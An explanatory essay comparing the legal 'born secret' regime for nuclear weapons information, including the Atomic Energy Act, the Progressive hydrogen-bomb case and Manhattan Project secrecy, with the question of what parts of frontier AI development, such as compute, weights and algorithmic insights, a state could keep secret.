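# Born-Secret Nuclear Knowledge and the Spread of AI Research: What Could a State Keep Secret?

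## What kinds of knowledge go into a bomb, and into an AI model?

The United States has tried to keep the design of nuclear weapons secret since the 1940s. Whether a government could do the same with advanced artificial intelligence (AI) depends first on what there is to hide. The builders of a nuclear weapon need physics that anyone can read in a library, designs and factory methods that governments guard, and a few kilograms of metal that is extremely hard to make. The developers of a frontier model, one of the most capable AI models at a given date, also combine public science with private technique and expensive machinery, but their product is a computer file.

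### How information becomes secret

Most US government secrets are secret because an official decided to classify them. President Barack Obama's executive order of December 2009, *Classified National Security Information*, allows classification only under four conditions. The official must have the authority to classify. The government must own or control the information, or have had it produced. The information must concern a subject on the order's list, which includes military plans and scientific matters relating to national security. And the official must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure would do. The expected damage sets the level: Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. The order also forbids officials to classify basic research with no clear link to national security. A company's own research, done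 neither for the government nor under its control, does not meet the second condition.

Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about nuclear weapons counts as classified from the moment it exists, whoever created it, which is why people call it "born secret". The historian Wellerstein (2022) explains in *Can Trump Just Declare Nuclear Secrets Unclassified?* that officials recognise such information by its content, and that they can declassify it but do not need to classify it first.

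### The ingredients of a bomb

Scientists had published the essentials of nuclear fission before the Second World War. In fission, a neutron splits a heavy atomic nucleus, releasing energy and more neutrons, which can split further nuclei in a chain reaction. After the war, veterans of the Manhattan Project, the US programme that built the first atomic bombs, told Congress that there was "no secret" to the bomb. According to Wellerstein, they argued that anyone with a well-equipped and well-funded laboratory could discover the same facts. Under the Department of Energy's regulation on nuclear secrecy, *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), officials still presume that basic science and general descriptions of how plants make nuclear material are unclassified.

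Design data covers the shapes, dimensions, materials and explosive timing needed to turn that physics into a device. The Manhattan Project's scientists first planned to fire one piece of uranium or plutonium into another to form a critical mass, enough to sustain a chain reaction. This would not work for plutonium, because it fissions spontaneously. According to Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, the result would have been a pile of poison and no explosion. Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory in New Mexico, had to develop implosion instead, in which explosive charges squeeze a hollow plutonium sphere until it becomes critical. Nobody there was sure that it would work until the Trinity test of July 1945. Officials now presume that detailed designs are secret. They presume the same of the properties of materials under the conditions of a nuclear explosion,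 if those properties are useful mainly for weapons. The properties of plutonium at ordinary temperature and pressure, however, are public.

Production know-how covers making the uranium and plutonium and machining the parts. The Department of Energy presumes that the details of critical production steps and components are secret. Much of this know-how is also tacit, which means people learn it by doing and from colleagues. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* includes definitions by the sociologists Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie, who distinguish tacit knowledge from explicit knowledge, which people can put into words or symbols and send as a document. Before World War II, physicists who had the published papers on the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, often could not build one without someone who had trained at Berkeley with its inventor, Ernest Lawrence.

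In the 1950s, the United States set up a second weapons laboratory at Livermore, California. The new designers had access to all the explicit knowledge from Los Alamos, but their first two tests failed, and one did not even bring down the tower that held the device. Dennis blames a lack of tacit knowledge. He adds that the newcomers had insisted on novel materials and techniques, so inexperience was not the only difference between the two laboratories. As further evidence, he notes that the US laboratories need roughly ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a creative weapons designer, and that the country had only about fifty designers of that standard at the height of the Cold War.

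MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, conclude that if people stopped designing nuclear weapons and trained no successors, the weapons would in a qualified sense become uninvented. Dennis instead estimates that a programme without the design skill will probably fail more often at first, cost more and take longer, but that the lack of skill is unlikely to stop it.

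The remaining ingredient is fissile material. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* explains that producers make weapons uranium by mining ore, processing it and enriching it to raise the share of the isotope uranium-235. They make plutonium by irradiating uranium in a reactor and reprocessing the spent fuel. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, counts just 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, as a "significant quantity". Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, quotes a common reading of the term as roughly enough material for one Nagasaki-type bomb. The agency itself defines it more cautiously as the approximate amount for which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be ruled out, after allowing for losses in processing.

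Producing those few kilograms took most of the Manhattan Project's money. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts spending through 1945 at about $1.19 billion for Oak Ridge, Tennessee, $390 million for Hanford, Washington, and $74 million for Los Alamos. The two production sites together cost about 21 times as much as Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the weapons. The project pursued three enrichment technologies in parallel at Oak Ridge, according to the National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?*, and Hanford had the large reactors and chemical plants for plutonium.

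### The ingredients of a frontier model

A language model begins as a very large set of adjustable numbers. In training, software repeatedly feeds it text, measures how badly it predicts what comes next, and changes the numbers slightly to reduce the error. The finished numbers are the model's weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, lists compute, data and algorithms as the three main inputs to this process. Compute means the chips and processing that developers use to train, test and run models.

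Some of the algorithms are public. In 2017, researchers published the transformer, the network design behind most of today's language models. A paper published the same year described reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards the answers people prefer.

Developers keep other techniques to themselves. The RAND study defines an algorithmic insight as a new technique, method or piece of design know-how that materially improves AI systems. It may concern the main training run, such as a better way of cleaning data, or it may improve a model after that run or make a finished model cheaper, faster or more capable in use. The combined value of such insights can be expressed in compute. Among language models from 2012 to 2023, the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, an efficiency gain of 2^(12/8), or about 2.8 times,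 per year. Developers have meanwhile increased the compute in frontier training runs about fivefold a year. Together, the two trends multiply "effective compute", the amount that older methods would have required for the same performance, by roughly 14 each year. These figures are averages over many models and don't measure the value of any single technique.

Better methods can partly replace hardware. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on compute for the final training run of its V3 model, which competed with leading US models on several benchmarks. That figure excludes earlier research and experiments, and analysts cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put the company's total hardware spending well above $500 million. DeepSeek's example therefore supports the claim that better methods save compute, but it doesn't show that a rival can do without it.

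Training data consists of text, computer code, images and other examples. Much of it comes from the public web, but developers select, clean and mix it in private. They also generate some of it with other models. The RAND study treats a raw dataset and the method of preparing it as separate assets, and counts only the method as an algorithmic insight.

Tacit knowledge matters here too, since an insight may exist partly in code and partly in the heads of the people who made it work. The tacit part of a technique can change over time. Dennis gives the example of the polymerase chain reaction, a method for copying DNA. At first each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" to make it work, but now laboratories buy a machine. Something similar happens in AI when a programmer packages a delicate training technique as free software.

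A model's weights, together with the code to run them, are the trained model. Anyone who has the weights file can use the model at once, adapt it, and learn something about the techniques behind it, but the file does not enable them to build the next model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore rate certain insights as, in some respects, more strategically valuable than any single model. Anyone may download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model, such as DeepSeek's V3, but its developer may still keep the training data and parts of the method private.

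A running model then produces results that may also be worth guarding, such as a chemical design, a proof or a working program. People who have never seen the weights can understand, use or leak these results. Developers can also train one model on the outputs of a stronger one, a method called distillation, so a company that sells access to a guarded model also supplies training data for rival models. Distillation is one of several ways for rivals to shorten the replication lag, the time between a frontier AI result and a rival's model that matches it. Any figure for that lag depends on whether it is measured from when a developer finishes a model or from when it releases the model, and on which test is used to judge a match.

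### The two lists side by side

A bomb and an AI model both require published science, private technique, practical skill and costly physical inputs. The model's training data, weights and results have no close counterpart in the bomb.

| What it is | How large it is | Where it resides | Can outsiders infer it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb: published physics | Textbooks and papers | Libraries and universities | Already public |
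| AI: published methods | Papers and free code | The internet | Already public |
| Bomb: design data | Drawings, specifications, simulation software | Weapons laboratories and their staff | Principles yes; exact details only with long calculation and testing |
| AI: unpublished algorithmic insights | From a few sentences to tens of thousands of lines of code | Code, documents, messages, researchers' heads | Some show in a product's behaviour; a subtle training trick may leave no trace |
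| Bomb: production know-how | Plant documents plus years of practice | Factories and their workers | General process yes; critical steps hardly |
| AI: tacit knowledge | Years of experience, with no file to measure | Researchers and engineers | Hardly; rivals hire the people or relearn the skill |
| Bomb: fissile material | About 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | Plants, guarded stores, weapons | Inference is no help; a builder must have the metal |
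| AI: compute | Buildings full of chips | Data centres | Inference is no help; a developer must buy or rent it |
| AI: training data | 800 gigabytes for The Pile, a public text collection from 2020; frontier collections are larger | Developers' storage; much of the source material is on the web | Sources partly; selection and mixture hardly |
| AI: weights | About one terabyte for a trillion numbers at eight bits each | Developers' servers, or anyone's computer if open-weight | The exact numbers hardly; distillation can imitate the behaviour |
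| AI: results the model produces | From one sentence to a large program | With whoever receives them | Another team may reach the same result independently |

### Protecting a material, a file and an idea

Fences and guards can protect plutonium, and inspectors can weigh it and notice a shortfall. Chips are also physical objects, but they are more like the Oak Ridge plants than the metal those plants produced, because the same chips can be used again to train the next model.

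The products differ more. Each new bomb needs its own fissile material, whereas copying a model costs almost nothing. A thief with a bomb design still needs a plant like Oak Ridge or Hanford to make that material, but a thief with a model's weights needs only enough chips to run it, far fewer than its developer needed to train it. The theft also leaves the original file in place, so an inventory won't reveal it. Defenders have an advantage because the file is stored in specific places. They can keep it on a small number of servers, ban it from laptops and monitor the connections through which a terabyte would have to leave.

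Knowledge spreads across people, conversations and documents, so protecting it largely means setting rules about who may learn what and whom they may tell. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong correlation between an insight's strategic value and how easy it is to protect. Experts at their workshop said that an idea as important as the transformer's central mechanism could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. But a training recipe is of little direct use to someone without the chips, data and engineers to carry it out, although that person could still sell it to someone who has them.

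## How does the born-secret rule work?

Governments and companies usually control knowledge by making people promise to keep it secret. But under the US government's reading of the Atomic Energy Act, someone who never worked for the government, never saw a secret document and never signed anything may still break the law by telling others their own idea. Congress passed the rule in 1946 and rewrote it in 1954. People have disputed ever since whether Congress meant the rule to reach that far, and the one court case that might have settled the question ended before an appeals court could rule.

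### From an open bill to a closed category

The first draft, Senator Brien McMahon's bill of December 1945, was fairly liberal. It promised that basic scientific information would be shared freely, and it allowed a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, to restrict only "related technical information". The Commission could therefore keep secret the methods of achieving results, but not the results themselves.

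That distinction lasted less than four months, according to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980). Early in 1946, news broke of Soviet spying on atomic projects in the United States and Canada. Secretary of War Robert Patterson warned McMahon's committee that the Espionage Act had gaps. For example, it did not stop people from passing on militarily valuable information that private persons had discovered. McMahon's committee gave up trying to separate basic science from technique. It changed the section's title from "Dissemination of Information" to "Control of Information" and created a new legal category, Restricted Data.

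The same senators doubted that control would work for long. Their report described the secrets as matters of science and engineering "that other nations can and will discover", and warned that the protection was growing weaker day by day.

### What the definition covers

The 1954 Act counts all data on three subjects as Restricted Data:

1. how people design, build or use atomic weapons;
2. how plants make "special nuclear material", chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium;
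3. how that material can serve as a source of energy.

The only exception is data that the government has declassified or moved out of the category. The 1946 version was almost the same, but it did not mention design (Quist, *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*). The third part made the category very wide because it covered civil power stations as well as bombs.

Restricted Data does not have to meet the usual conditions for classification, such as an official's decision or government control of the information. The Act never directly calls the data "classified", but its provisions for declassifying the data imply that it is.

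The Act forbids communicating the data to people without authority to receive it. Department of Energy witnesses told the House committee that the Act did not ban merely possessing the data, and private researchers who had never had access to government secrets did not have to submit their work for clearance. However, anyone who made an invention useful in producing or using special nuclear material had to report it to the department or apply for a patent within six months, and the department also saw those patent applications.

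### Did Congress mean private ideas?

The textual argument for including private data is that Congress wrote "all data", with no limit to data that the government owns or pays for. In a study that the House committee printed with its report, Richard Hewlett, the Department of Energy's chief historian, traced the question through the Commission's files and found that the government's own lawyers were never quite sure of the argument.

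In 1947 the attorney general wrote to the Commission that there was "considerable indication" that Congress had meant to cover private work. He added that an amendment could remove any doubt, perhaps by inserting words such as "whatever the source or origin". The Commission passed his letter to the responsible committee in Congress, which did nothing.

For the next decade the Commission avoided the problem. Companies that wanted nuclear secrets had to sign contracts or accept permits that bound them to secrecy whatever the statute meant. In 1960, several firms took an interest in the gas centrifuge, which enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas. Small, easily hidden centrifuge plants might one day supply cheap bomb material. In April 1961, the Commission extended its permit rules to centrifuge work, even by companies that wanted no access to government data.

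Hewlett found the first explicit statement of the doctrine in a draft regulation of July 1964. The draft extended Restricted Data to information generated by any person, "even though he may never have been engaged" in government atomic work. Wayne Barrett, a Justice Department lawyer, objected the following year that controlling private research would have been a drastic step, and that he would have expected Congress to mention it. The New York City Bar Association argued similarly in 1967 that Congress had had no reason to consider private research, because important private work began only after 1954. It said the definition of Restricted Data alone was "fragile support" for so large a limit on individual rights, and it also thought the proposed regulation was unconstitutional.

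The Commission redrafted the regulation several times and shelved it in 1969. It went back to negotiating contracts with companies whose research came too close to weapons. No money changed hands under these contracts.

The bar association slightly overstated its case when it claimed that nobody at the 1946 hearings discussed private data, since Patterson had complained about private discoveries. But his remark concerned a gap in a different law, and it is weak evidence that Congress chose to close the gap for every citizen. It is safer to conclude that Congress wrote words broad enough to cover private ideas and never directly discussed whether the law should cover them.

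### How data leaves the category

Section 142 of the Act sets out how data leaves the restricted category. The responsible agency, first the Commission and now the Department of Energy, must release data once it determines that the data can be published "without undue risk to the common defense and security". Under the 1946 Act, release could not "adversely" affect defense and security at all. Quist considers the older test much more severe because the newer one leaves officials room for judgment. The 1954 Act also requires the agency to continuously review the whole category.

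A release can cover an entire subject. In August 1948 the Commission released mathematics, instruments and most physical and biological research, except work on fission, weapons and the heaviest elements. Its general manager told Congress in 1956 that later discoveries in a released area were not born classified.

It is less clear whether the government can reverse a declassification. In 1980 Eric Fygi, the Department of Energy's deputy general counsel, doubted that it could, because one declassification decision may release thousands of documents. But a 1998 department regulation allowed officials to classify new information in a subject they had already declassified, provided that the information had not spread widely in public.

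Some data leaves the Restricted Data category but stays classified as Formerly Restricted Data. It mainly concerns the military use of nuclear weapons, such as where the armed forces store them, rather than their design. The energy and defense departments jointly decide which data to move, and the move allows military staff to see it with an ordinary military clearance. Sharing it with another country still requires a formal agreement. If the two departments disagree about publishing it, the president decides.

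### Penalties and injunctions

A private citizen's criminal liability for disclosing Restricted Data depends on state of mind. Under the law in 1980, disclosure with intent to injure the United States or to give a foreign nation an advantage carried up to life imprisonment. Disclosure with "reason to believe" that someone would use the data for either purpose carried up to ten years. Government employees and contractors could be fined up to $2,500 for knowingly giving the data to an unauthorised person, even if they had no such intent or reason to believe it would be used that way.

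The government can also act before a disclosure, because the Act lets the attorney general ask a court for an injunction against a person who is about to violate it. An injunction against a publisher is a prior restraint, which US courts presume unconstitutional. If the government overcomes that presumption, a judge can issue a preliminary injunction without a jury. The government has to show only that it is likely to win and that waiting would cause irreparable harm.

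### Private work under the rule

Officials mostly got people to comply by asking them. In March 1950 the Commission asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. The magazine deleted several sentences and destroyed the printing plates, along with 3,000 copies it had already printed. In the later 1960s four companies stopped their private centrifuge research when the Commission asked them to.

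Under the 1998 regulation, private information could become Restricted Data only if the secretary or deputy secretary of energy personally decided so in writing. According to Quist, the first such decision came on 26 June 2001, when the secretary made certain information about SILEX (Separation of Isotopes by Laser Excitation), a method of using lasers to enrich uranium, Restricted Data.

This procedure fits badly with the statute, because information that is secret from birth should not need a signature to make it secret. For private work, the regulation makes the system more like ordinary classification, with a very senior official making the decision. But the department wrote the regulation and could rewrite it, and the words "all data" are still in the Act.

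The best-known student case is that of John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who wrote a paper in the 1970s on how to design a fission bomb from public sources. In popular retellings, the government seized or classified the paper, but this is best treated as unconfirmed. In his additional views in the 1980 House report, Representative Paul McCloskey counted nine people whose writings the Department of Energy had classified although they believed they were using published information. Three were private citizens, and Phillips was not among them.

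One of the three was another student, Dmitri Rotow of Harvard. In May 1978 he found a weapons document on the shelves of the public library at Los Alamos and wrote a paper about it. The department classified the paper. A year later he went back and found a second report that officials had declassified by mistake, and it soon became evidence in court.

### *The Progressive* and the hydrogen bomb

The other two private citizens on McCloskey's list were Howard Morland and Charles Hansen. Morland was a freelance writer who had taken a few undergraduate science courses and had no security clearance. *The Progressive*, a small left-wing monthly in Madison, Wisconsin, commissioned him to write about nuclear secrecy. Over about six months he read published articles, toured weapons plants with official permission and interviewed government employees, usually telling them who he was. He used what he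 learned to work out how a hydrogen bomb operates. He and his editors wanted to show that secrecy was futile and that it kept citizens out of a debate they had a right to join.

On 27 February 1979 the Department of Energy received a copy of the article, with a letter from the managing editor asking it to check the technical details. Officials concluded that a significant part of the article was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those passages, but the magazine refused. The government sued on 8 March and won a temporary restraining order the next day.

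The government argued that Morland's article was born classified even if it was his own original work, and did not accuse him of stealing documents. It also argued that public facts could become secret when someone had "drawn together, synthesized and collated" them into something dangerous. For example, suppose ten published articles each contain one correct statement among several wrong guesses. A writer who picks out the ten correct statements and fits them together has produced something that no reader of any single article had. The government conceded that a minor part of the sensitive material was available in scattered public sources, but maintained that most of it was not public in the form Morland gave it and that the article had a core nobody had published before.

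The defendants answered that any diligent reader could find the information. They relied partly on a wartime espionage case against a man named Heine, who had compiled a report on the US aircraft industry for Germany from magazines, catalogues, conversations and world's fair exhibits. A federal appeals court decided in his case in 1945 that the Espionage Act did not cover information from sources lawfully open to anyone. *The Progressive*'s lawyers also argued that the Atomic Energy Act was unconstitutionally vague because an ordinary citizen had no reliable way to know what was Restricted Data and what officials had released.

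The judge sided with the government in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*. Warren (1979) found that the article contained concepts vital to the bomb that were missing from the public literature. He also gave weight to the skill involved in compiling it. His example was the British physicist G. I. Taylor, who calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph published in *Life* magazine, as very few people could have done.

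The opinion therefore only partly supports the claim that compiled public facts can be secret. Warren believed that some of the concepts were new to the public, so he never had to decide whether a compilation of only public facts could be secret.

He accepted that a country would need large industries and gifted scientists to build a hydrogen bomb, but he thought the article might help a medium-sized nation avoid approaches that would fail. He noted that French physicists had overlooked a basic feature of chain reactions in the late 1930s, and that no one had spotted the error for about a year. Only five countries had the hydrogen bomb some twenty-six years after the first American test. Even if other countries would eventually build one, how long it took them mattered.

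Warren then had to overcome the presumption against prior restraint. The Supreme Court had suggested in *Near v. Minnesota* (1931) that a government might stop a newspaper from printing troop movements in wartime, and Warren thought the technical details of a hydrogen bomb were comparable. He distinguished the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court had let newspapers print a classified history of the Vietnam War. Those papers concerned past events, the government had given no convincing reason why they endangered security, and no specific statute authorised an injunction.

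A "disparity of risk" decided the matter for him. Wrongly stopping the article would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, but a later court could correct that mistake, whereas wrongly allowing it might "pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". He also saw no plausible reason why the public needed technical details to debate nuclear policy.

Warren's ruling is weakest on immediacy. Two justices in the Pentagon Papers case had required direct, immediate and irreparable harm. Warren ruled that the government had met this test, but the harm he described was that publication "could possibly" help some unnamed country build a weapon sooner. That country would still have had to complete several uncertain steps, probably over years. When he compared the risks, Warren also assumed the worst outcome from publication. By that reasoning, a judge could restrain almost any publication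 that the government linked to nuclear war.

Judge Warren was reluctant to issue the injunction. On 26 March he offered the parties a panel of five mediators: two weapons scientists, two people from the media and a lawyer or retired judge. The magazine's lawyer replied that the editors would not negotiate over their First Amendment rights, according to the New Zealand newspaper the Press, in *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb* (1979). Warren then issued the preliminary injunction, although as far as he knew, no US court had ever restrained a publication in this way.

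In June Warren refused to lift the injunction. The defence had produced the report that Rotow found at Los Alamos, but Warren did not think that declassifying it by mistake had put its contents in the public domain.

While the appeal was pending, Hansen, a computer programmer in California who collected information about nuclear weapons as a hobby, wrote an eighteen-page letter disclosing substantially the same data. He sent it in late August to members of Congress and several newspapers. On 15 September a second federal judge ordered a student newspaper in Berkeley not to print it. The next day the *Madison Press Connection*, which was not on the government's list of recipients, published the letter in full, which made the appeal moot.

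The Justice Department abandoned its cases on 17 September, saying that publication had made them moot. The Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeals in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) on 1 October, and Morland's article appeared in the November issue. A settlement in September 1980 released about 95 percent of the sealed court papers, and the government agreed not to prosecute anyone. The defendants had to pay about $250,000 in legal expenses themselves.

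### What the case left undecided

No appeal court reviewed Warren's reasoning. It remains unsettled whether Restricted Data includes the work of a citizen with no government connection, and whether an injunction against publishing such work is constitutional. Warren did not expressly discuss the born-classified concept, although the House Committee on Government Operations thought he had arguably accepted it by implication. He held that the Act's ban on communicating data covers printing it in a magazine. Two legal scholars had searched the legislative history some years earlier and found nothing on that question.

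Parker (2009) writes in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)* that the opinion still provides precedent for classification decisions. The House committee called its value as precedent unclear, which seems more accurate. The case never reached a final judgment, and a trial court's preliminary ruling does not bind other courts, though another judge may find it persuasive.

### Is the rule a good idea?

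The main argument for the born-secret rule is that a new discovery may be dangerous before any official has heard of it, and under an ordinary classification system its discoverer could lawfully publish it immediately. Government lawyers told Warren that Congress had wanted time to assess such information before it got out. In 1980 the Department of Energy called the concept as vital in an age of proliferation and terrorism as it had been after the war. Supporters need not believe that secrecy lasts forever, since, as Warren argued, a delay of a few years can be worthwhile when the subject is a hydrogen bomb.

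Critics in the 1950s worried most that the rule would hold back science and industry. In 1953 the lawyer Oscar Ruebhausen proposed that atomic data should be "born free" except in defined areas such as weapons, and an expert panel recommended a similar approach in 1956. In 1957 V. Lawrence Parsegian, a professor of nuclear engineering, complained to Congress that only a select few were allowed to know the state of reactor technology, so only they could be expected to improve it. He also observed that the secret programme had produced surprisingly few patentable ideas. The Commission denied that the rules were hindering progress, and warned that moving reactor information into the ordinary defence secrecy system would give the military more say over what stayed secret.

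That complaint applies less to a rule confined to weapons, but even that rule is hard to enforce. Private citizens need not submit their work, so officials often learn of it only when the author or a reader sends it to them. Once the work is in print, an injunction is useless. A conviction is also hard to get, because prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the writer intended to harm the United States or had reason to expect such harm.

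McCloskey suspected that the government preferred an untested law. At a hearing in March 1980, he asked whether the threat of using the Act was a more important weapon than the Act itself. Fygi answered, "That may very well be true in this case". McCloskey thought this was especially unfair to government scientists, who could lose their reputations without getting a trial. He proposed a bill that would exempt lawfully published data and anything derived from it, and would punish private citizens only if they specifically intended harm. Congress did not adopt it.

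The hardest objection is that enforcing the rule can confirm the secret. Department of Energy security rules barred weapons experts from confirming or denying published descriptions of weapons. But to win its injunction, the government had to persuade a judge that Morland was right. Harold Brown, the secretary of defense, swore in a public affidavit that the article correctly described, in general, how a thermonuclear weapon works. A consultant swore that it went far beyond any other publication in identifying the design the United States used. When four scientists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator to complain that these statements had given away classified information, the department classified their letter.

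If the government had not sued, the article would have been published, but a foreign weapons designer would have had to weigh it as an amateur's theory against several others. Warren's published findings removed much of that uncertainty by stating that public sources suggested a number of possible designs and that none of those sources correctly described the American one. Prosecuting an author after publication also risks confirming that the material is genuine, because the government has to show this in open court or find a way to prove its case behind closed doors.

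## How did the Manhattan Project keep its secrets, and what leaked?

When Congress created the Restricted Data category in 1946, it continued controls that the Army had enforced throughout the war. The Army had taken over many of these from civilian scientists, and the earliest were voluntary. American physicists began withholding papers on fission before their government took any interest in stopping publication.

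### The physicists censor themselves

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, had been thinking about nuclear chain reactions since 1933. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, Szilard heard about the discovery of fission in January 1939 and soon asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on it secret. Fermi replied, "Nuts!" He doubted that a chain reaction would work and thought publication was basic to scientific morality.

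Szilard and his friends nevertheless came close to an agreement. Physicists would send their papers to journals to establish who discovered what first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists promised support, but Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused. The group doubted that everyone would comply, needed the credit to raise money, and had read American press reports suggesting that the main facts were already out. In April 1939 it published an estimate that each fission released three or four neutrons. Physicists in Britain and Germany then alerted their governments, and both countries began official research.

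The war made physicists more willing to withhold their results. In February 1940 Szilard asked the *Physical Review* not to print his calculations for a nuclear reactor. That spring Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson measured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to withhold the result, but agreed when George Pegram, a senior colleague at Columbia, made the same request. In late May Louis Turner of Princeton held back a paper predicting that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new fissionable element, later named plutonium.

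The government had declined to organise the censorship of fission research. At a meeting in April 1940, an admiral suggested that the scientists impose whatever censorship they felt necessary. In June Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, persuaded journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of physicists before printing them. The committee released harmless papers and circulated sensitive ones to a limited number of researchers, promising that these would eventually be published under their original dates.

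This system depended on authors and editors noticing which papers were dangerous. On 15 June 1940 the *Physical Review* printed a report from Berkeley on the production of neptunium, the first step on Turner's route to plutonium. The Berkeley scientists had not seen the connection with fission, and British scientists protested. Rudolf Peierls, a refugee physicist in Birmingham, also published a mathematical paper on critical mass, after wondering whether he should. In the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway, the historian of the Soviet bomb, explains that two Soviet physicists used Peierls's paper to calculate that a bomb would need only about 10 kilograms of fissile material.

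### Did the missing graphite result matter?

A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. The two practical candidates were graphite, a form of carbon, and heavy water, which contains a rare form of hydrogen and was extremely scarce. Fermi and Anderson's unpublished measurement favoured graphite. In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen, in Heidelberg, measured German graphite and concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons. The German programme relied on heavy water from then on and never obtained enough.

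Weart thinks publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war, and Quist thinks it might have significantly changed the German effort. Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, argue that Germany gave up graphite mainly because it could not make graphite pure enough.

Physicists express a nucleus's chance of absorbing a neutron as a target area. A German theorist had calculated that a graphite reactor could work only if carbon's value was at most 7.8 millibarns. Bothe measured 7.5, plus or minus 1. His figure was too high, partly because he used an inaccurate value for how carbon scatters neutrons, which Fermi also used. Bothe also missed traces of boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly. Siemens's best graphite contained about seven boron atoms per million, more than any graphite the Americans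 considered for their experiments.

Wilhelm Hanle, a physicist in Göttingen, found the boron a few months later. The German Army's review of February 1942 mentioned the impurity but described purer carbon as practically impossible to make. Germany had lost its supply of American petroleum coke, the best raw material, and its steel mills needed all the coke they could get. The Americans found an unusually pure coke at an oil company in Pennsylvania. They gave the largest graphite manufacturer a top-priority order and had it run its furnaces hotter and for longer.

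Park and colleagues make a strong case that materials held Germany back. The German physicist Werner Heisenberg had also predicted in 1939 that carbon's value would be 3 millibarns, the figure Fermi obtained the next year, so the American paper would have confirmed a German prediction. That confirmation would still have suggested that impurities explained Bothe's result, perhaps early enough for someone to look for better coke. Withholding the paper probably denied Germany a useful clue, but there is little evidence that it prevented Germany from building a reactor, let alone a bomb.

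### A gap in the journals

Georgii Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, helped discover in 1940 that uranium sometimes fissions spontaneously. During the war he noticed that American journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear physics. He concluded, correctly, that the United States had a secret project, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin urging him to start one too.

It is unclear whether the letter would have achieved anything by itself, according to a 1995 review of Holloway's book *Stalin and the Bomb* in The New York Review of Books. By then the Soviets had better evidence. In October 1941 they had received a report from Britain's MAUD committee that found a uranium bomb was feasible. The source was almost certainly John Cairncross, a British official who spied for the Soviet Union. Nobody acted on the report at first, because the German army was approaching Moscow and Lavrenty Beria,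 the head of the secret police, suspected a trap. Stalin ordered a small research project in September 1942, after more intelligence arrived about German work.

Flerov could therefore tell that the physicists were hiding something, even though their censorship kept the results from him. Specialists who follow a field closely will notice when its best-known authors all stop publishing at once.

### How the compartments worked

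Quist traces the Manhattan Project's compartmentalization to the National Defense Research Committee, a body of civilian scientists set up in 1940. Its leaders wanted to convince the armed services that academics could keep secrets, so they took an oath of allegiance, made chief investigators sign secrecy pledges, and gave each person only the classified information that their task required. General Leslie Groves, who usually gets the credit or the blame for the policy, kept it and enforced it more strictly after he took charge of the project for the Army in September 1942.

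The Army's two basic rules were that people could have information only if they needed it for their jobs, and only as much as they needed. Only Groves knew about the entire project, according to the Nuclear Museum, and nobody could travel between sites without his permission. The Army also divided up blueprints, spread orders for raw materials among several suppliers, and had some equipment made in one place and assembled in another. Groves gave many of his instructions aloud because, as he explained in Voices of the Manhattan Project's *General Leslie Groves's Interview Part 6*, anything on paper "became a security hazard".

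At Oak Ridge, many of the operators of the electromagnetic separation plant were young women recruited from nearby towns. They watched dials and turned knobs to keep the needles in range, and most did not know that the machines were enriching uranium. At Hanford, senior engineers from the chemical company DuPont knew that they were making plutonium, but most of the tens of thousands of construction workers knew only that the job was important to the war. At Los Alamos, the scientists generally knew that they were designing a bomb, while many of the machinists and technicians officially did not.

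The Army isolated Los Alamos more than the other sites because the scientists there knew so much. Censors read residents' mail, which all went through one post office box in Santa Fe. The best-known physicists travelled under false names, such as "Henry Farmer" for Fermi.

Groves also had to keep the project out of the newspapers. *Piecing together of bits of published information* (2025), a post on the blog Isegoria, reproduces the three principles from his memoir. The first two were that nothing published should disclose vital information or draw attention to any part of the project. The third was to take special care to keep such matters out of any publication that an enemy agent, or a reader who knew enough science to guess the rest, was likely to see. In June 1943 the government's Office of Censorship asked editors not to mention atomic energy or uranium, and most complied, although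 the request was voluntary.

Manhattan Project officials could not stop people reasoning from what was already public. In March 1944 the magazine *Astounding Science Fiction* printed a story about a uranium-235 bomb. Army investigators looked for a leak, but the editor told them the science came from papers published before the war.

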